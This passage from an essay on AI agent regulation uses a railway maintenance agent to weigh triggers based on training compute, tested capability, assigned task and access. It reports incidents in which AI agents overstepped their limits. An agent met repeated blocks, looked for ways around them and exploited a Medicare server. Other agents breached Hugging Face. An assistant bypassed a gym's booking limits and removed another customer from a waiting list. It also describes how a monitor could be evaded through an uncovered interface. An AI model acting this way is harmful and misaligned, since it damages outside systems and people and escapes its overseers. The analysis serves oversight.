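- It could rate the whole agent for the most dangerous thing it might do. The language model would then need evidence for that integrity level even when it was counting crews, and nobody knows how to produce such evidence.
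- It could rate each request as it arrives. But the request to reduce delays does not mention inspections. The agent decides to move one halfway through the job, after the rating.
- It could rate each action the agent is able to take. With 12 tools and ten calls per job, there are about 62 billion possible sequences of tools, even ignoring what each call contains. There are still only 12 tools, and engineers can work out the worst thing each can do.

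Rating actions is the most practical of these, although it changes the question from what the agent is for to what it can do.

A hazard-based rule starts from possible accidents, such as a train derailing on a defective rail or hitting a crew working on the track. Working back from these accidents with STPA leads to constraints on the agent's orders. For example, no order may move an inspection past its deadline without an engineer's approval, or send a crew onto a line until the signaller has closed it to trains. A human planner should obey the same constraints. They apply whichever tools the agent uses and however the planner words the request. An ordinary program could enforce them as a runtime monitor, checking every order before it is sent.

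The constraints have to cover the whole plan as well as each order. Suppose 40 inspections are due by Friday, and the agent moves them all to Friday to keep trains running earlier in the week. Each order still meets its deadline, so a monitor that checked one order at a time would approve all 40. But if the crews can do only 15 inspections a day, 25 will be overdue by Saturday morning.

The agent can also cause harm by changing the system that the analysts studied. If it can run code on the railway's network, it might edit a deadline in the database or send orders through an old interface that the monitor doesn't cover. Either would create a control path missing from the analysts' STPA diagram. The railway can therefore rely on the monitor only to the extent that it has evidence that the agent has no other route to the crews.

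### The same model in a different system

Even if a railway buys a model that someone else has tested thoroughly, the test results may not hold in the railway's own system, because they depend on the harness, the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a reasoning test in which an AI system has to work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

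Those scores measure ability, but Srinivasan and colleagues found that safety-related behaviour can also change when several copies of a model work as a team. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which the task described as fatal if missed. The agents had 400 patient records to work from, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100, 28 of them sepsis cases.

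The agents had two incompatible goals. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching 95% of cases required treating at least 27 patients, so the average cost would be at least $1,445. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up.

One study compared an agent working alone with a team of nine agents, in which a project manager divided the job among eight programmers. All nine ran on the same model as the single agent. The team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 with Claude Opus 4.7, and about one with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

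A second task, building a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, produced a different ranking. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. An assessor could not have predicted either result from how each model behaved alone, and a team's good result on one task would have been a poor guide to its result on the other.

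Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Another model read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents, because each programmer kept to its own part. Across the models, a single agent's program scored 24 points higher than a team's. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The behaviours explained much less of the gap in the recommender task.

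A statistical adjustment like this can't prove what caused the gap, but the researchers also changed the teams directly. Group chats and peer reviews did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, raised the sepsis score by 26 points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification from the project manager raised the gain to 32 points.

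The experiments used only Claude models and tasks with a built-in conflict, so teams with compatible goals might show smaller gaps. Railways do face such conflicts, since inspections delay trains. If a railway replaced its maintenance agent with separate agents for defects, crews and timetables, each might do its part correctly while none checked for overdue inspections. The railway would need to produce new safety evidence even though it had kept the same model, tools and purpose.

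An expert quoted by Scimex, a science news service, draws a similar conclusion from a test in which an agent broke into several computer systems. The expert says evaluators need to look at the full sequence of an agent's actions, because changing its tools, access, time or safeguards may lead to very different behaviour.

### What the Medicare agent's task was

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The incident is a good test of whether regulators could classify agents by the tasks people give them, because this agent's task is on record. Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, described the task as internet research into public medicine spending (*Press conference*, 2026). OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that the access happened during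 internal training and evaluation, so no customer was involved.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the breach using documents tabled in parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then turned to the Medicare site, where people can request reports without an account, and found a way to run commands on the server through the request page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

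Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) pointed out in September that OpenAI's public account did not support the government's claim that the agent had written a test file to the server. But OpenAI's email to the agency, quoted by Information Age, confirms the claim.

Any sensible scheme would put research into public spending in its lowest risk class, because the task involves reading published figures and a wrong answer would harm nobody directly. A reviewer who saw only the task would have approved it. To notice the hazard, the reviewer would have needed to know that the agent could send requests to live servers, was good enough at hacking to exploit a flaw, and had no safeguard to stop it. Albanese said that the agent met repeated blocks and looked for ways around them. An analyst who asked what the agent would do when a website refused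 a request might have foreseen this.

Most research tasks given to agents presumably end without a breach, but the sheer number of runs weakens the case for classifying by task. OpenAI discovered the incident in a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If only one harmless-looking run in 100 million ended in a break-in, two billion runs would produce 20 break-ins.

A smaller incident followed the same pattern. According to CybersecAsia's *First autonomous agentic attack documented in Australia* (2026), a man in Melbourne asked an assistant built with the agent software OpenClaw to book a place in a popular gym class. The assistant got around the booking system's limits to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

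Classifying the task would have worked better in July, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share models and data. The models' assigned task was a benchmark of maximum cyber capability, according to a notice from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), and it clearly needed strict containment. Even so, the classification would have been an incomplete guide. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the agent also reached infrastructure tied to the project behind the benchmark, which suggests it was still pursuing its assigned objective after leaving the test environment.

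A task label describes what the person wants and can show how much harm a wrong answer or a successful result would do. It reveals much less about the methods an agent may try when the obvious one fails.

### Rules triggered by training compute

Lawmakers have also attached requirements to the general-purpose model inside an agent, before anyone decides how the model will be used. To pick out the models that matter, both the European Union and California chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

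The EU AI Act imposes some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, such as keeping technical documentation. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must also test it, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider can argue that its model lacks the capabilities that justify these extra duties, and the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it used less compute.

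California's law on frontier models, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later stages such as fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

For a standard language model, engineers estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens would need

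6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is nearly ten times the EU threshold and just below California's. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations and 29 days to perform 10²⁵.

Training compute has practical advantages as a trigger. A developer can estimate it before training begins, so duties can apply before the model exists. Two auditors with the same records should also get roughly the same figure, whereas they may disagree about whether a system has the "capacity to infer". Compute is still a technique-based trigger, because it depends on how developers built the model, and a hand-written program has no training compute.

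The weakness of California's compute threshold is that a better training method can produce an equally capable model with less compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), quotes Anthropic as adding that many "used considerably less", and notes that the figures include the training that follows pretraining. A reply to the post points out that the statement covers most models, not all, so Anthropic's largest could still be above the threshold. Even so, the threshold on its own would miss many models near the frontier.

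IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic now favors a lower compute threshold as a result. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the company had regarded 10²⁶ FLOPs as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June it had proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors. McCandlish also said the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. That claim needs more support, since McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic does not know other developers' training figures.

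Lowering the threshold would help for a while. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years, and lawmakers would have to lower the threshold again. Each reduction would also cover more models that nobody considers dangerous.

A threshold based on training compute cannot distinguish between two uses of the same model. The railway could use the model to answer questions about crew rosters or let it send people onto the track, and the training compute would be the same. Duties on the developer can still help the railway, for example if they produce test results and incident reports it could not obtain itself, but the railway cannot learn from these whether its own agent will misread a blank due date.

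### Rules triggered by tested capability

McCandlish also argues that regulation should take account of what models can do and how much they speed up AI research. A capability trigger would apply duties once a model passed some test, such as breaking into a realistic copy of a company network. Such a test measures the hazard more directly than training compute does. The Medicare agent could exploit the server because it had the skill, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

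The rule would have to define the test carefully. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. A lab would not cross a limit until it could better understand and monitor its models. Kaplan sees value in the measure but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models tasks such as writing code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly as agents, and pretraining loss would miss much of what makes the maintenance agent useful or dangerous.

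Testing the finished agent deals with that problem, but the result can depend on the harness used. Suppose a law imposed duties on any system that scored above 80% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 Astra would score above the threshold in one harness and below it in the other. A developer could avoid the duties by submitting the lower score, without falsifying anything. Regulators could require testing with the best setup the developer knows of, but a customer might later build a better one.

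A passed test is stronger evidence of what a model can do than a failed one, because passing proves that the model can do the task at least sometimes, while failing shows only that it did not do the task under those conditions.

The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches both happened while OpenAI was training or evaluating its models. A rule triggered by the results of capability tests would have applied too late to cover the tests themselves, and a rule triggered by commercial release would have applied even later. Compute is a better trigger for rules on containment during testing, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before there is anything to test.

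### Rules triggered by access and authority

Assurance requirements could depend on what a railway lets its agent access and what it lets the agent do without approval. The table shows how this might work for the maintenance agent.

| What the agent can do | Worst plausible result | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Read defect, crew and train records | A planner relies on a wrong answer | Records of every query |
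| Run code on an isolated computer | A bad schedule | Evidence that the computer has no network access or passwords |
| Propose work orders | A planner approves a dangerous one | Evidence that planners notice errors |
| Issue work orders | An inspection becomes overdue and a train derails | An independent check of deadlines and crew capacity, at the integrity level for the hazard |
| Cancel speed restrictions | A train derails at full speed | No access |

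Engineers can do this kind of analysis without knowing what the planner will request. It also works for a hand-written scheduler, whose orders would need the same check. If the railway later allowed the agent to issue orders instead of proposing them, the requirements would immediately become stricter, even though the model was the same. EASA's AI levels, which rise as people hand over authority, have a similar effect in aviation.

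The main difficulty is defining access. OpenAI had not given its agent permission to write files on an Australian government server. But the agent appeared to have permission to read web pages, and because of a flaw in the server, requesting a page was enough to create a file. A rule that put "read-only" agents in the lowest class would therefore have repeated the mistake of classifying agents by their task label. Access has to mean everything the agent could reach with its skills, including other people's systems.

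Assessors therefore have to judge an agent's access and capability together. A weak model is unlikely to break into anything even with an open internet connection, and isolating a computer leaves nothing to attack for a strong model that may otherwise be able to break in. When a railway upgrades the model in an existing agent, access that was safe may become unsafe, so the upgrade should prompt a new review even if the agent's permissions stay the same.

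| Trigger | When it can apply | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Efficient models, and what a customer connects the model to |
| Tested capability | After testing | Skills that appear only in another harness |
| Assigned task | When someone makes a request | Steps that the agent chooses for itself |
| Access and authority | Before anyone connects the agent | Access that the agent gains through a flaw |

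These triggers suit different organisations. A model's developer can report its compute and test its capabilities but may never learn that a railway is using it. The railway knows which databases its agent can open but has no practical way to measure how good the model is at hacking. If a rule put every duty on one of them, that organisation would have to provide evidence that only the other could produce.

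### Official advice on agents

After the gym incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It told them not to give agents broad access or decision-making authority, and recommended that a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, particularly where these might affect other people or outside services. The advice is about AI agents, so its coverage depends partly on technique, but the precautions depend on tasks, access and authority. It does not mention training compute or the type of model.

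Booking a gym class is a very low-risk task, so the limit on tasks would not have prevented the incident that prompted the advice, but the limits on access and authority might have. If the assistant had needed approval before changing another customer's booking, its user could have refused, provided the assistant described the step accurately and the user understood it.

Approval is also hard to maintain when there are many orders. If the maintenance agent issued 400 orders a day and a planner took two minutes to check each one, checking them all would take more than 13 hours. The planner would start approving orders without reading them. The railway would do better to require approval only for orders that move inspections or send crews onto the track, and leave the rest to an automatic check. It would then need evidence that the software sorting the orders never sent a dangerous one to the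 automatic check.

The Directorate also advises organisations that develop websites and online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly. This advice is almost entirely neutral about technique, since a human attacker could have exploited the flaw in the Medicare server just as the agent did.

None of this advice is binding, and the Directorate does not say what evidence would show that an agent's access is narrow enough or that its supervisor is paying attention. Albanese said lessons from the Medicare incident would inform Australia's legislation on AI standards, and Information Age reports that the government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. If the drafters turn the advice into law, they will have to decide whether "low-risk" refers to the request a person makes or to everything the agent could do in trying to fulfil it.
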